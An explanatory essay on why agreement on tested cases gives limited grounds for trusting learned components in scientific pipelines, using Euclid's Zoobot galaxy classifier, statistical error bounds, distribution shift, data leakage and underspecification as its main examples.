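# Why scientists distrust learned components that match existing systems on tested cases

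## What is a learned component, and what does it replace?

A scientific pipeline is the chain of steps that turns an instrument's raw output into a published result. For most of the history of scientific computing, people wrote each step themselves as an equation, a rule or a measuring procedure. Over roughly the last ten years, scientists have replaced many of these steps with learned components, which are models trained on data. A learned component often agrees very closely with the step it replaces, but many scientists still distrust it because, they argue, comparing the two can show very little.

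### A galaxy survey, from camera to result

Euclid, a space telescope that the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in July 2023, is imaging billions of galaxies to study dark matter and dark energy. Its first major data release, on 12 November 2026, covers over 900 million of them. In *Euclid DR1-Foundation*, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) explains that the mission sorts its data into three levels: raw frames from the spacecraft; calibrated images, spectra and source catalogues; and products designed for cosmology. The November release does not include the cosmology products, which follow in mid-2027 because, according to ESA's *DR1 Timeline* (2026), the teams need more time to process and validate them.

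A camera records a galaxy as a patch of light. Software corrects for the known quirks of the detector, another program marks which pixels belong to the galaxy and counts them, and others measure its brightness and estimate its distance. The next step classifies its shape as a smooth ball of stars or a disc, and records whether it has spiral arms and how many. With shapes for enough galaxies, an astronomer can work out how common barred spirals were at different times in the history of the universe. This is the published result, and any error in the shape step directly affects it.

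Astronomers have long measured the shapes of galaxies in two ways, by fitting formulas and by eye. A Sérsic profile is a formula that describes how a galaxy's light fades from the centre outwards, using a few numbers such as a radius and a steepness. A program adjusts those numbers until the formula matches the image. Bars, spiral arms and the long tails of stars that collisions pull out are too irregular for the formulas, so astronomers judged them by eye or relied on Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers answer a fixed tree of questions about each image. Historically, about 40 volunteers judged each galaxy, and the share who chose each answer was the measurement. This was slow. Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* that each Galaxy Zoo catalogue came out 3.5 to 5 years after the telescope data.

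For Euclid's first small release, in March 2025, Walmsley and colleagues handed the visual inspection of galaxies to a trained model called Zoobot and had a catalogue within weeks. Zoobot runs inside the mission's pipeline, alongside the formula-fitting programs.

### The vocabulary

Zoobot is a *learned component*, a step in a scientific pipeline that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from theory or written rules. The Sérsic fit is a *conventional process*, which people build from explicit rules, equations or procedures whose assumptions they can state.

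A Sérsic fit and a learned component such as Zoobot both involve adjusting numbers to data, so the line between them needs some care. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, a position paper by an astrophysicist and a mathematician, count a method as machine learning if its capability grows substantially with more data. A Sérsic fit does not qualify, because its form is fixed and extra data only makes its few numbers more precise, roughly with the square root of the amount. For Zoobot, *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), a companion paper under the same series title that describes how the pipeline builds its catalogues, lists 22.5 million adjustable numbers. Galaxy Zoo voting falls between the two. Its questions, number of votes and arithmetic are all written down, which puts it with the conventional processes, but nobody can write down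 what happens when a volunteer looks at a picture.

*Training* is the procedure that sets the adjustable numbers. Write the component as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all those numbers together. Given n examples, each an input xᵢ with a known answer yᵢ, the training program searches for a θ that makes the average error small:

(1/n) Σ error( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

For Zoobot, x is an image and y is the share of volunteers who chose each answer. The model was trained on examples, without anyone writing a definition of a spiral arm. Its builders first used 820,000 images from earlier surveys, with over 100 million votes. The Euclid team then kept almost all of θ fixed and fitted only a final layer, which turns the model's numerical summary of an image into predicted votes. For the version in the pipeline, they used 1.56 million new annotations of Euclid images.

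*Tested cases* are examples, kept out of training, on which scientists compare the component with the conventional process or with measurements. To test Zoobot, the team picked 3,500 galaxies at random and collected 25 volunteer votes on each, compared with five for most galaxies. For galaxies on which more than 80% of the volunteers gave the same answer, Walmsley and colleagues report over 99% accuracy on 7 of the 13 questions and at least 95% on every one. Results across all 3,500 are more mixed, partly because the volunteers' votes are noisy. On the harder task of predicting what share of volunteers chose each answer, the typical error is under 10 percentage points, but it ranges from about 4 for "is this disc edge-on?" to 17 for two-armed spirals.

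The *training distribution* is the range and relative frequency of the situations the training examples came from. Zoobot's Euclid examples came from the southern half of the survey, and volunteers saw only galaxies that were bright or covered more than 1,200 pixels, about 1% of the catalogue. The team chose such high thresholds partly because volunteers might have lost interest if they had seen many featureless blobs.

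*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training and test data and those in which scientists later use the component. If p(x, y) is how often input x occurs together with correct answer y, a shift means that p in later use differs from p in training. Either the mix of inputs has changed, or the right answer for a given input has. Walmsley and colleagues, for example, released a second Euclid catalogue alongside the pipeline's, with the size limit lowered to 700 pixels. This added 184,395 fainter or smaller galaxies, nearly half of the second catalogue, and the team had shown none of them to volunteers. They write that they "cannot make any performance claim" for these galaxies. They did inspect some of the images themselves and thought the model worked about as well as before. They suggest that it might do so because blurrier images may be an easier task and because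 the earlier surveys contained similar ones. A column in the catalogue lets users leave these galaxies out.

### Where learned components go

Scientists use learned components for many jobs besides measuring shapes. Hogg and Villar review the uses of machine learning in scientific work, and five of them matter most for trust.

- Deciding which data to keep. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle collider near Geneva, record far more collisions than anyone can store, so a system called the trigger chooses which to save within a tiny fraction of a second. Trained classifiers can reproduce the choices of a first-principles model as well or nearly as well, with far less computation. Hogg and Villar add a condition: the team must preserve the exact version of the classifier, so that people can work out years later what it tended to select.
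- Labelling objects. Scientists have careful labels for a few objects, train a model on those, and use it to label the rest. This is Zoobot's place. Hogg and Villar warn that small biases in such labels can become serious once someone averages over a whole catalogue.
- Emulating a simulation. An *emulator* is a learned model that its builders train to reproduce the output of a simulation at lower cost. Cosmologists need enormous numbers of simulated universes to compare with a survey like Euclid, and the full simulations are often too expensive to run that many times.
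- Modelling nuisances, meaning whatever is in the data that the scientist does not want: instrument noise, or the glow of the Milky Way in front of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Nobody needs to understand the nuisance for its own sake. Hogg and Villar even regard a very flexible model as the cautious choice for this job, because if it had every opportunity to explain an effect away and could not, the effect is more believable.
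- Proposing candidates for later testing, such as molecules that might make drugs. In the November 2026 release, machine learning and thousands of volunteers together picked out around 15,000 strong gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass visibly bends the light of something behind them. The ESA press release that telescoper reproduces calls them "systems"; Leroy and Escoffier (2026), in *Télescope spatial Euclid*, the French announcement of the same data, more carefully call them candidates.

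The same error rate does more harm when nobody checks the results. A false lens candidate only wastes some telescope time, because somebody follows it up and discovers the mistake, but usually nobody checks a false label.

### Two standards for a good model

Zoobot's results are a success by the usual standard of machine learning. Hogg and Villar argue that natural science has a more demanding standard, and that the two standards strongly conflict.

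On their account, machine learning practitioners consider a model good if it predicts held-out data well, and its internal workings hardly matter. They can replace a 23-layer network with a 42-layer one without any analysis, and nobody objects as long as the predictions hold up. Researchers have shown that small deliberate changes to an input can fool a network badly. The typical remedy was to add more examples to the training data, and most of the field did not conclude that the method was wrong.

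Natural scientists also want their models to predict well, but they expect a theory to explain data in several domains and fit with other confirmed principles, such as conservation laws. They usually most want to know about things they cannot observe directly, like the interior of the Sun. Hubble and Humason's discovery that the universe is expanding let astronomers predict the redshifts (the stretching of light) of further galaxies, but it mattered because of what it revealed about the age and history of the universe. A neural network that predicted the same redshifts would not have counted as an important discovery. *Getting It Right vs Getting It Done* (2024), by the physicist behind 4gravitons, makes the same distinction between wanting the answer and wanting to know how one reached it.

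Hogg and Villar also cite Kepler, who in 1609 described the paths of the planets as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. They say that the older Ptolemaic model, with the Earth at the centre, predicted held-out data equally well, and that astronomers preferred Kepler's because it fitted other ideas, especially Copernicus's Sun-centred system and Newton's theory of gravity.

This example is historically shaky. Kepler's tables cut the error in the predicted position of Mars from as much as 5 degrees to minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree), so a judge who cared only about held-out data would have chosen Kepler too. And Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, long after Kepler's death. The example works much better with Ptolemy and Copernicus. Tables built on either system were usually wrong about Mars by about 2 degrees, and Gingerich points out in *The great Martian catastrophe and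 how Kepler fixed it* that both were off by close to 5 degrees for a few weeks every 32 years, so predictive accuracy could not decide between them. Yet the two systems disagreed about what orbits what, and the Sun-centred one led to a theory that also covers comets and the moons of Jupiter.

One might object that the two cases differ, because Kepler had a theory, whereas Zoobot is a measuring step that nobody uses to explain galaxies. Hogg and Villar largely accept this. They think scientists may use models they don't understand for the parts of a project they don't need to understand, provided those parts are testable and have been tested. The case for using such a model therefore depends heavily on the tests.

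### The argument for distrust

Certifying a component means having good grounds to rely on its output in cases nobody will check. The argument against certifying a learned component by its test results is that they don't provide those grounds.

1. On the tested cases, the learned component agreed with the conventional process, or with measurements.
2. Many different models would have shown the same agreement on those cases while giving different outputs on others.
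3. Science looks for cases unlike the tested ones.
4. Therefore agreement on the tested cases, taken alone, does not certify the component for the cases science is looking for.

Premise 1 reports what happened, but each score depends on which cases it includes. Zoobot's 99%, for example, leaves out the galaxies that volunteers found hard to classify.

Premise 2 has a weak form that is trivially true. A second classifier could copy Zoobot on every galaxy bright or large enough for the volunteers' selection and answer "smooth" for all the others. It would match Zoobot's score on the 3,500 tested galaxies and be useless on the 184,395 extra ones. Nobody would build this classifier, and a critic can fairly say that a contrived rival is no reason to doubt a real model. The premise has force only if ordinary, good-faith training can produce models that match on the tests but differ on other data.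 Hogg and Villar note that networks with different designs can give nearly identical predictions after training on the same data. Whether those networks also agree on unfamiliar data is an empirical question.

Examples readily support the claim that science looks for unfamiliar cases. Fast radio bursts, which are brief and powerful flashes of radio waves, first turned up as outliers in data that astronomers had collected for other purposes. Euclid also discovered a comet by accident in September 2026, according to telescoper. But much scientific work studies familiar cases. Someone who wants the share of spirals among bright, nearby galaxies is using Zoobot on much the same population that the volunteers labelled, so premise 3 is close to false for that use. Someone looking for a kind of galaxy that no one has described is in a far worse position, even with the same model and test score.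 The argument therefore has to be judged separately for each use of Zoobot.

The conclusion leaves room for other kinds of evidence, such as the team's own look at the smaller galaxies, and does not imply that the component is wrong about anything. The four-line argument also applies to more than neural networks. A Sérsic fit that had matched expert measurements on 3,500 galaxies would be just as uncertified if the match were all that anyone knew about it. But astronomers also have the formula for the fit, so they can work out what it will do with a galaxy fainter than any they have tried. Much of the dispute is about how much that extra knowledge is worth.

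## What does agreement on tested cases establish?

A test on held-out cases supports a precise statistical claim about how often a learned component disagrees with the existing system. Suppose the n test cases come independently from one distribution, and the builders fixed all of the component's parameters before anyone looked at those cases. The component's true disagreement rate is the share of all cases from that distribution on which it would differ from the existing system. Nobody can observe this rate directly, but the disagreement rate on the n test cases estimates it, just as the share of heads in n tosses estimates a coin's probability of landing heads.

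From this coin-toss picture Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives a limit on how far a lucky test can flatter a component. For any small number d, with probability at least 1 − d,

true rate ≤ observed rate + √( ln(1/d) / (2n) )

With d = 0.05, the margin on the right is about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 cases and about 2.1 points for 3,500 cases, the size of Zoobot's test. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

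A much tighter limit holds when all the tested cases agree. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all agree is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Setting this bound equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives ln(20)/n, so the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Langford warns against the common shortcut of taking the average plus or minus two standard deviations. When there are no disagreements, this gives an error bar of zero width, as if the test had proved the component perfect.

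The 95% describes the testing procedure. If a component's true disagreement rate were above 3/n, at most 5% of such tests would find no disagreements. The 95% is not the probability that this particular component's rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on prior beliefs about the component.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the component works, so it holds for a network with 22.5 million adjustable numbers as well as for a formula with three. Testing can therefore establish something even about a model nobody understands, but the limit of 3/n depends on the two conditions. Langford describes the independent draws as the only assumption in his framework that nobody can verify, and his own example, predicting rain, satisfies it only roughly because neighbouring days resemble each other. The other condition fails if a team tries 100 versions on the same test cases and keeps one that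 makes no errors. Each version had its own chance of passing by luck, so ln(20) becomes ln(2,000), and the limit rises from 3/n to about 7.6/n. This increase is modest, but readers can account for it only if the team reports how many versions it tried.

### Where the permitted errors can sit

After 10,000 cases with no disagreement, the limit on the disagreement rate is 0.03%, which allows 300,000 disagreements in a billion events. Most experiments could tolerate these if they were spread evenly over all kinds of event, but the limit does not depend on where they fall, and they may all lie in the rare class that the experiment was built to find. A test of 10,000 events has about a 5% chance of including none from a class that makes up 3 in every 10,000. In that case, a component that got every event in that class wrong and all others right would still get a perfect score.

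The test provides almost no evidence about rarer classes. If a class makes up one event in a million, the expected number in a test of 10,000 is 0.01, so about 99 such tests in 100 contain none. A billion events contain about 1,000 members of the class. The component could get all 1,000 wrong and its overall disagreement rate would be 0.0001%, which is 300 times lower than the limit. A random test needs about 3 million cases to have a 95% chance of including even one member. It needs about 300 million to include about 300 members, the number of cases without a disagreement required to bring the limit within the class down to 1%. Collider triggers routinely face this problem because they have to pick out rare collisions from an enormous number of ordinary ones.

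The obvious remedy is to test on the rare class separately. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, explains that regulators use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk, including for subgroups such as one age band or one sex. Scientists can likewise collect or simulate 300 known members of a rare class and test the component on them. This works well, but only for classes that somebody has already described, because scientists can't collect examples of a class they don't know about.

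The same review warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects seem more common than they are. This also applies to learned components, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. A component that showed no disagreements in 10,000 test cases might disagree only once in ten million.

### When the mix of cases changes

So far the later cases have come from the same distribution as the test. Now let q(x) be how often situation x occurs in testing and p(x) how often it occurs in later use, and suppose that no situation is more than w times as frequent as before. If the right answer for each situation stays the same, then

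new error rate = Σ p(x) · error(x) ≤ w · Σ q(x) · error(x) = w × old error rate

The error rate can grow by at most a factor of w. A limit of 0.03% becomes 0.3% if w is 10 and 30% if w is 1,000. If w is above about 3,300, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the error rate.

*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) proves a more general inequality, in which other measures of the mismatch can replace the largest ratio, and shows that it cannot be improved much. The paper's construction increases the frequency of exactly those cases on which a model errs. Something similar could happen in practice, because a scientist who searches a catalogue for strange objects deliberately makes them more frequent, and a trained model could plausibly err on them.

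For a situation that never occurred in testing, q(x) is zero, w is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Theorists usually rule this case out by assumption. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) notes that learning can be impossible when the old and new situations do not overlap, and then assumes that w is finite. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) criticizes this assumption as so strong that a model fitted only to old data can improve on the new data at the same rate as on the old, without any correction for the shift.

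A few unfamiliar cases can raise the average error rate only slightly. If a share u of later cases lies outside anything in the test, the new error rate is at most w × old error rate + u, where w now covers only the familiar cases. If u is 1%, the unfamiliar cases add at most one percentage point to the error rate, although the component may be wrong on every one of them. For the second, larger Zoobot catalogue, u is nearly half, so nearly half of that catalogue could be wrong under this bound. Any reassurance about those galaxies has to come from looking at them, because the test included nothing like them.

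When new data differ from the old, statisticians sometimes try to correct for the shift by giving more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes two artificial cases with the same source distribution. Reweighting is an efficient correction in one case, but in the other, where the right answers on the new data are different, it drives the error on the new data towards 100%, while the unadjusted model's error tends to zero. Someone without labelled examples from the new data could not tell which case they were in.

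### Hume and Goodman

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones relies on the premise that the unobserved cases will resemble the observed ones. Logic cannot prove this premise, because nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because past cases are evidence about future ones only if one already accepts the premise. Hume thought people make the inference out of habit, not reason. In the mathematics above, his premise is the condition that later cases come from the tested distribution, or that w is small. Testing more cases from the old distribution makes the observed rate more precise but does not show that this condition holds. But Hume's argument applies equally to Kepler's ellipses and the Sérsic formula, so it cannot be a reason to distrust learned components in particular.

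Nelson Goodman added a second problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The record therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds not examined by then are blue. Goodman argued that the date in the definition doesn't make grue more artificial than green, because a person who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". So even someone who grants Hume's premise still has to say in what respect new cases will resemble old ones. With a Sérsic fit, anyone can read the answer off the formula. With a trained network, the design and training procedure determine the answer without anyone stating it,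 and under underspecification they could determine it in many ways that all score the same. Goodman thought that people rightly prefer "green" because they have used it in many successful predictions, a history that a newly trained network lacks.

### Agreement with a system that makes mistakes

The bounds above apply to how often the component disagrees with the existing system, not how often it is wrong. Suppose the existing system is wrong on a share e of cases and the component disagrees with it on a share D. The component can only be wrong where the existing system is also wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most e + D. It is at least the difference between e and D. If the existing system is wrong 2% of the time and the component agrees with it on 99% of cases, the component's error rate is between 1% and 3%, so it could make half as many mistakes as the system it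 replaces or 50% more.

If the existing system is wrong on 2% of cases, a component that agrees with it on every case is wrong on the same 2%, while a component that makes no mistakes agrees with it on only 98%. A team that chooses between versions by their agreement score would therefore pick the worse one. Having an expert review the disagreements helps a lot and takes little work, since a 1% disagreement rate on 10,000 cases leaves only 100 to check. However, this review can't uncover mistakes that the two systems share.

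A learned component is likely to share the existing system's mistakes when that system supplied its training data. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, describe a network that predicts how fast the ice of Greenland's Humboldt Glacier moves, given its thickness and the friction underneath. The training data came from a simulation that uses simplified equations for flowing ice, because the full equations take much more computation to solve. Even if the network matches that simulation closely, it inherits the errors introduced by the simplification. Jakeman and colleagues accept this bias because a simulation that needs less computation can produce more training examples, but they ask modellers to measure how much the bias changes the final answer.

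### Contaminated tests

Everything so far assumes that the test cases were kept properly separate from the training data. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, have collected evidence that in published work they often aren't. They call this problem *data leakage*, a false link between the inputs and the right answers that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The link inflates the model's test results but is absent in the situations the researchers make claims about.

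Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. In four of them, training has contact with the test data: there is no separate test set, the same examples appear in both sets, or researchers use the whole dataset when they fill gaps or choose which variables to keep. In another, an input reveals the answer, such as when a patient's blood-pressure drugs are used to predict high blood pressure. In the other three, the test cases do not represent the cases in the claim. The test may include data from before the training period, other samples from the same patients, or only the easy cases, as in an autism study that left out the borderline ones. Quoting Zoobot's 99% as its score on all galaxies would be the same mistake.

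Their most thorough example is about predicting civil war. In 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, far outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen outbreak of war above a randomly chosen case of peace. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The random forest scored 0.94, and the three logistic regression models scored between 0.69 and 0.90.

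The preprint of the Princeton study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), explains the error. Over 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there at all. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the known ones. They ran it on the training and test data together and included the outcome, war or peace, among the variables. For a test case that had ended in war, the program could therefore fill in values typical of wars, and the random forest then predicted war from numbers derived partly from the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps using only the training data, the random forest's score dropped to 0.64, and one of the older models did better, at 0.68. They caution that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor basis for any score, including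 the corrected ones.

Two published critiques of the 2016 paper had missed the fault, and it remained in the code that Muchlinski and colleagues revised in response. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 civil war papers that had shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. A surprisingly good test score is therefore some evidence that the test is faulty.

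Their latest count, on Princeton University's running list *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, was last updated in May 2024. It lists 41 papers from 30 fields that report such errors, affecting 648 papers in total, up from 294 papers in 17 fields in the 2023 article. These totals don't give an error rate for science as a whole, because the papers are not a representative sample. Rates within individual reviews vary widely. A review of legal research found faults in 156 of 171 papers, while one of software engineering found them in 11 of 58. In AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the total is a vast underestimate, because in many fields a systematic search finds leakage in most of the studies it covers. They also say that a faulty test removes the support a paper offered for its claim but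 does not make the claim false.

### Validation domain and application domain

Even a clean test may not show how well a model handles unknown cases. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026), an interview, describes a team that trained a model on data from 22 million enzymes to predict an enzyme's function from its sequence. The team had separate training, validation and test sets, and the paper looked sound. The team then applied the model to 450 enzymes whose function nobody knew and checked three in the laboratory. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied one of the 450 for over a decade, and had already disproved the paper's conclusion about it experimentally. When she looked at the rest, she found hundreds of errors, and 135 of the supposedly novel results were already in UniProt, a public protein database.

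Engineers who build simulations distinguish a model's *validation domain*, the conditions under which they compare it with observations, from its *application domain*, the conditions under which they will use its predictions. Jakeman and colleagues extend this distinction to learned models. They ask modellers to specify both domains at the outset, along with one for checking the code against simple known solutions and one for calibrating the model, which means adjusting its inputs until it matches observations of the real system.

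For the Humboldt Glacier, modellers would calibrate a model on the speed of the ice surface, then validate it on how fast the grounding line, where the ice leaves the bedrock and starts to float, has moved over the last decade. They would then use the model to predict the change in the glacier's mass by 2100. Each stage involves more complex physical processes than the one before and has less data to check against, and there are no data for 2100. A model that has learned only from recent conditions may do badly in a warmer climate, even if it matches the last decade well.

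Machine learning researchers also use the word "validation", but in "cross-validation" it means estimating accuracy on data like the training data. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish this from validation in the engineers' sense, and add that even passing the engineers' validation is not final acceptance, which has to depend on accuracy in the application domain. A credibility framework described in Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* similarly lists whether the data are representative separately from whether predictions agree with held-out data.

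This requirement is awkward for the engineers, because people build such models largely to make predictions where no experiment is possible. Jakeman and colleagues want modellers to estimate every source of uncertainty, calculate its effect on the prediction, and agree with users in advance on how much uncertainty is acceptable. They admit that one source, the difference between the model's structure and reality, is hard to handle this way in both conventional and learned simulations. They report that researchers have begun to estimate extrapolation error for hybrid models, which embed a less reliable part inside physical equations that modellers trust, but that reliable methods for purely learned models still need significant research.

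## Why do models that agree on every test part ways on new data?

In a simplified example, astronomers want to separate spiral galaxies from smooth ones, and in all their images the spirals are blue and the smooth galaxies are red. One model relies on shape and another on colour. Both classify all 10,000 test cases correctly, so by the rule of three each has an error rate below about 0.03% on images from that camera. Then the observatory installs a new camera that gives 10% of galaxies the wrong colour. The colour model now misclassifies those galaxies, while the shape model still classifies every galaxy correctly.

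The test couldn't distinguish the two models because shape and colour matched in every image. Ten million more images from the old camera wouldn't have helped, because shape and colour would have matched in those too, but a single image of a red spiral would have been enough to distinguish the models.

Let A stand for shape and B for colour, each +1 if it points to a spiral and −1 if it points to a smooth galaxy. A simple model computes aA + bB and answers "spiral" if the total is positive. On the old images A equals B, so the total is (a + b)A, and the model classifies every old image correctly as long as a + b is positive. When A and B differ, the answer follows the feature with the larger weight. A model with a = 3 and b = 1 therefore gives the same outputs on the old images as one with a = 1 and b = 3, but when shape and colour disagree, the first follows shape and the second follows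 colour.

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and each step changes a weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies. Since the two features are equal on every training image, each step adds the same amount to both weights, and the difference between a and b never changes. Training programs usually start from small random weights, so whether the finished model relies on shape or colour depends on those random values.

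### The same effect in working models

This example is contrived, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly Google researchers, looked for the effect in models meant for practical use in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many different functions whose error on the training distribution is close to the lowest that the model's design allows. This is harmless if the functions all behave alike on new data, but if they don't, the test score gives no reason to prefer one over another.

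Their simplest case is an epidemic model with no neural network in it. In a population of N people, S can still catch the disease and I are infected, and the number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β (I/N) S − I/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S is close to N and the right-hand side is roughly (β − 1/D) I. Infections grow exponentially, and the early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/D. For example, D = 1 with β = 1.1 and D = 20 with β = 0.15 both give growth of 0.1 per day, so cases double about once a week. At the peak, however, about 0.4% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 30% in the second.

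D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations and fitted β and D to its early phase. The fits matched the data equally well but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, depending on the fitting program's starting value for D. The equations were exactly right, so the predictions differed only because the early data could not determine both β and D. Epidemiologists can narrow down such values with outside evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus, but there is no comparable evidence for the weights of a neural network.

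For a neural network nobody can list the members of F*, so the team sampled them. They retrained the same pipeline several times, changing only a small detail, usually the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. They confirmed that the copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, then ran *stress tests*, with inputs chosen to probe a specific behaviour that average performance does not reveal. If the copies differ much more on a stress test than on the ordinary test, and the ordinary scores don't predict which copy does best, the pipeline is underspecified for that behaviour.

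### Three kinds of stress test

A *shifted* test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. A bigger network first trained on 300 million other images was more accurate overall, but accuracy also varied more between its copies on some of the altered photographs.

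Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, and the seeds account only for the spread around that average, so most of the damage is common to all 50 copies. D'Amour and colleagues say their method gives an underestimate, because changing the seed explores only a small part of F*. There may be a copy that handles pixelation well that none of the 50 runs reached, but the experiment can't show that there is.

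Their medical example is a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They tested ten copies of it on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies' AUC scores varied more on these 287 photographs than on the 3,712 in the ordinary test, and by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two copies also had nearly the same calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease) on all four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

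The genomics example is closest to the galaxy one. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that they are nearly interchangeable as predictors, so analysts group them into clusters and keep one from each. Using data from UK Biobank, a large British health database, the team built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. All predicted about equally well for British participants. Results varied far more for "non-British" participants, and the rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A popular software tool's choice of variants was slightly better than a random one in the British group and no better in the other. These scores are weighted sums that anyone can read, so underspecification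 doesn't require an opaque model.

A *stratified* test splits the ordinary test set into groups and compares performance between them. Among ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, accuracy varied more on some skin types than on the whole test set. For type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, this extra variation was less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). But the team checked four skin types, so one such result is weak evidence, and they call the analysis exploratory.

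A *contrastive* test changes something about an individual input and checks whether the output changes in an unexpected way. D'Amour and colleagues ran such tests on a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. Hospitals usually measure kidney function in a routine morning blood test, and doctors order extra tests at other times for patients who need closer monitoring. The time of a test therefore partly reflects the staff's judgement. The team shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Fifteen versions of the network that had scored similarly on ordinary tests all got worse after both changes, some much more than others. Two versions that differed only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions at different points in the patients' records. Kidney function does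 vary somewhat over the day, but that would not explain why two versions of one network reacted so differently.

### When the best score requires the wrong feature

Some models fail on new data for a different reason, which D'Amour and colleagues call *structural*. They cite a skin cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. A doctor may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignores the ink loses real information and scores lower on the test. In later use, there would be no ink, because the network would assess the lesion before any doctor had marked it.

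The galaxy example becomes structural if blur hides the shape of some galaxies, so that the shape model is right on only 95% of images from either camera. The colour model still scores 100% on the old camera and 90% on the new one. Anyone who chooses by test score now picks the colour model, which is worse on the new camera.

In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, a sound model can score just as well on the test, but training may not produce it. A constraint that excludes the misleading feature then does not lower the score on the ordinary test. The kidney network seems to be such a case, because a version trained without time stamps scored the same as the original.

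Retraining with new seeds can reveal underspecification, but it is a poor check for structural failure. Using the ink would help every copy of the skin cancer network fit the training data, so the copies could all make the same mistakes.

Researchers often call both problems *shortcut learning*, which means relying on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model trained on cows in pasture and camels on sand might label any animal on green grass a cow. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes such shortcuts as quite common across machine learning benchmarks, including medical ones.

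Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that a model should identify birds by their shape and ignore the background, while colour is useful for identifying traffic signs. If two features predict the label equally well, the data don't show which one the model should use, so somebody has to supply that knowledge. They also trained several networks together and penalized any two that responded to the same small changes in an input. On questions about photographs, three of these networks gave identical answers for most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the picture.

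### Do better test scores carry over?

The main empirical reply is that models with better ordinary scores usually do better on shifted data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data, with both scales stretched near 0% and 100%. The points often fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models tested on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Accuracy was often much lower on the shifted data, but the ordinary score predicted it.

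This result is compatible with that of D'Amour and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because Miller's team compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour's compared copies with nearly equal scores. Suppose accuracy on the shifted data has a standard deviation of 20 points across all the models. Even if a line accounts for 99% of the variance, a standard deviation of 2 points remains around it, since √0.01 × 20 = 2. That is about the size of the spread that D'Amour's team found with pixelated images, though the comparison is rough because Miller's team fitted their lines on the stretched scales. The line is therefore good evidence against using a mediocre model, but much less help in choosing between several excellent ones.

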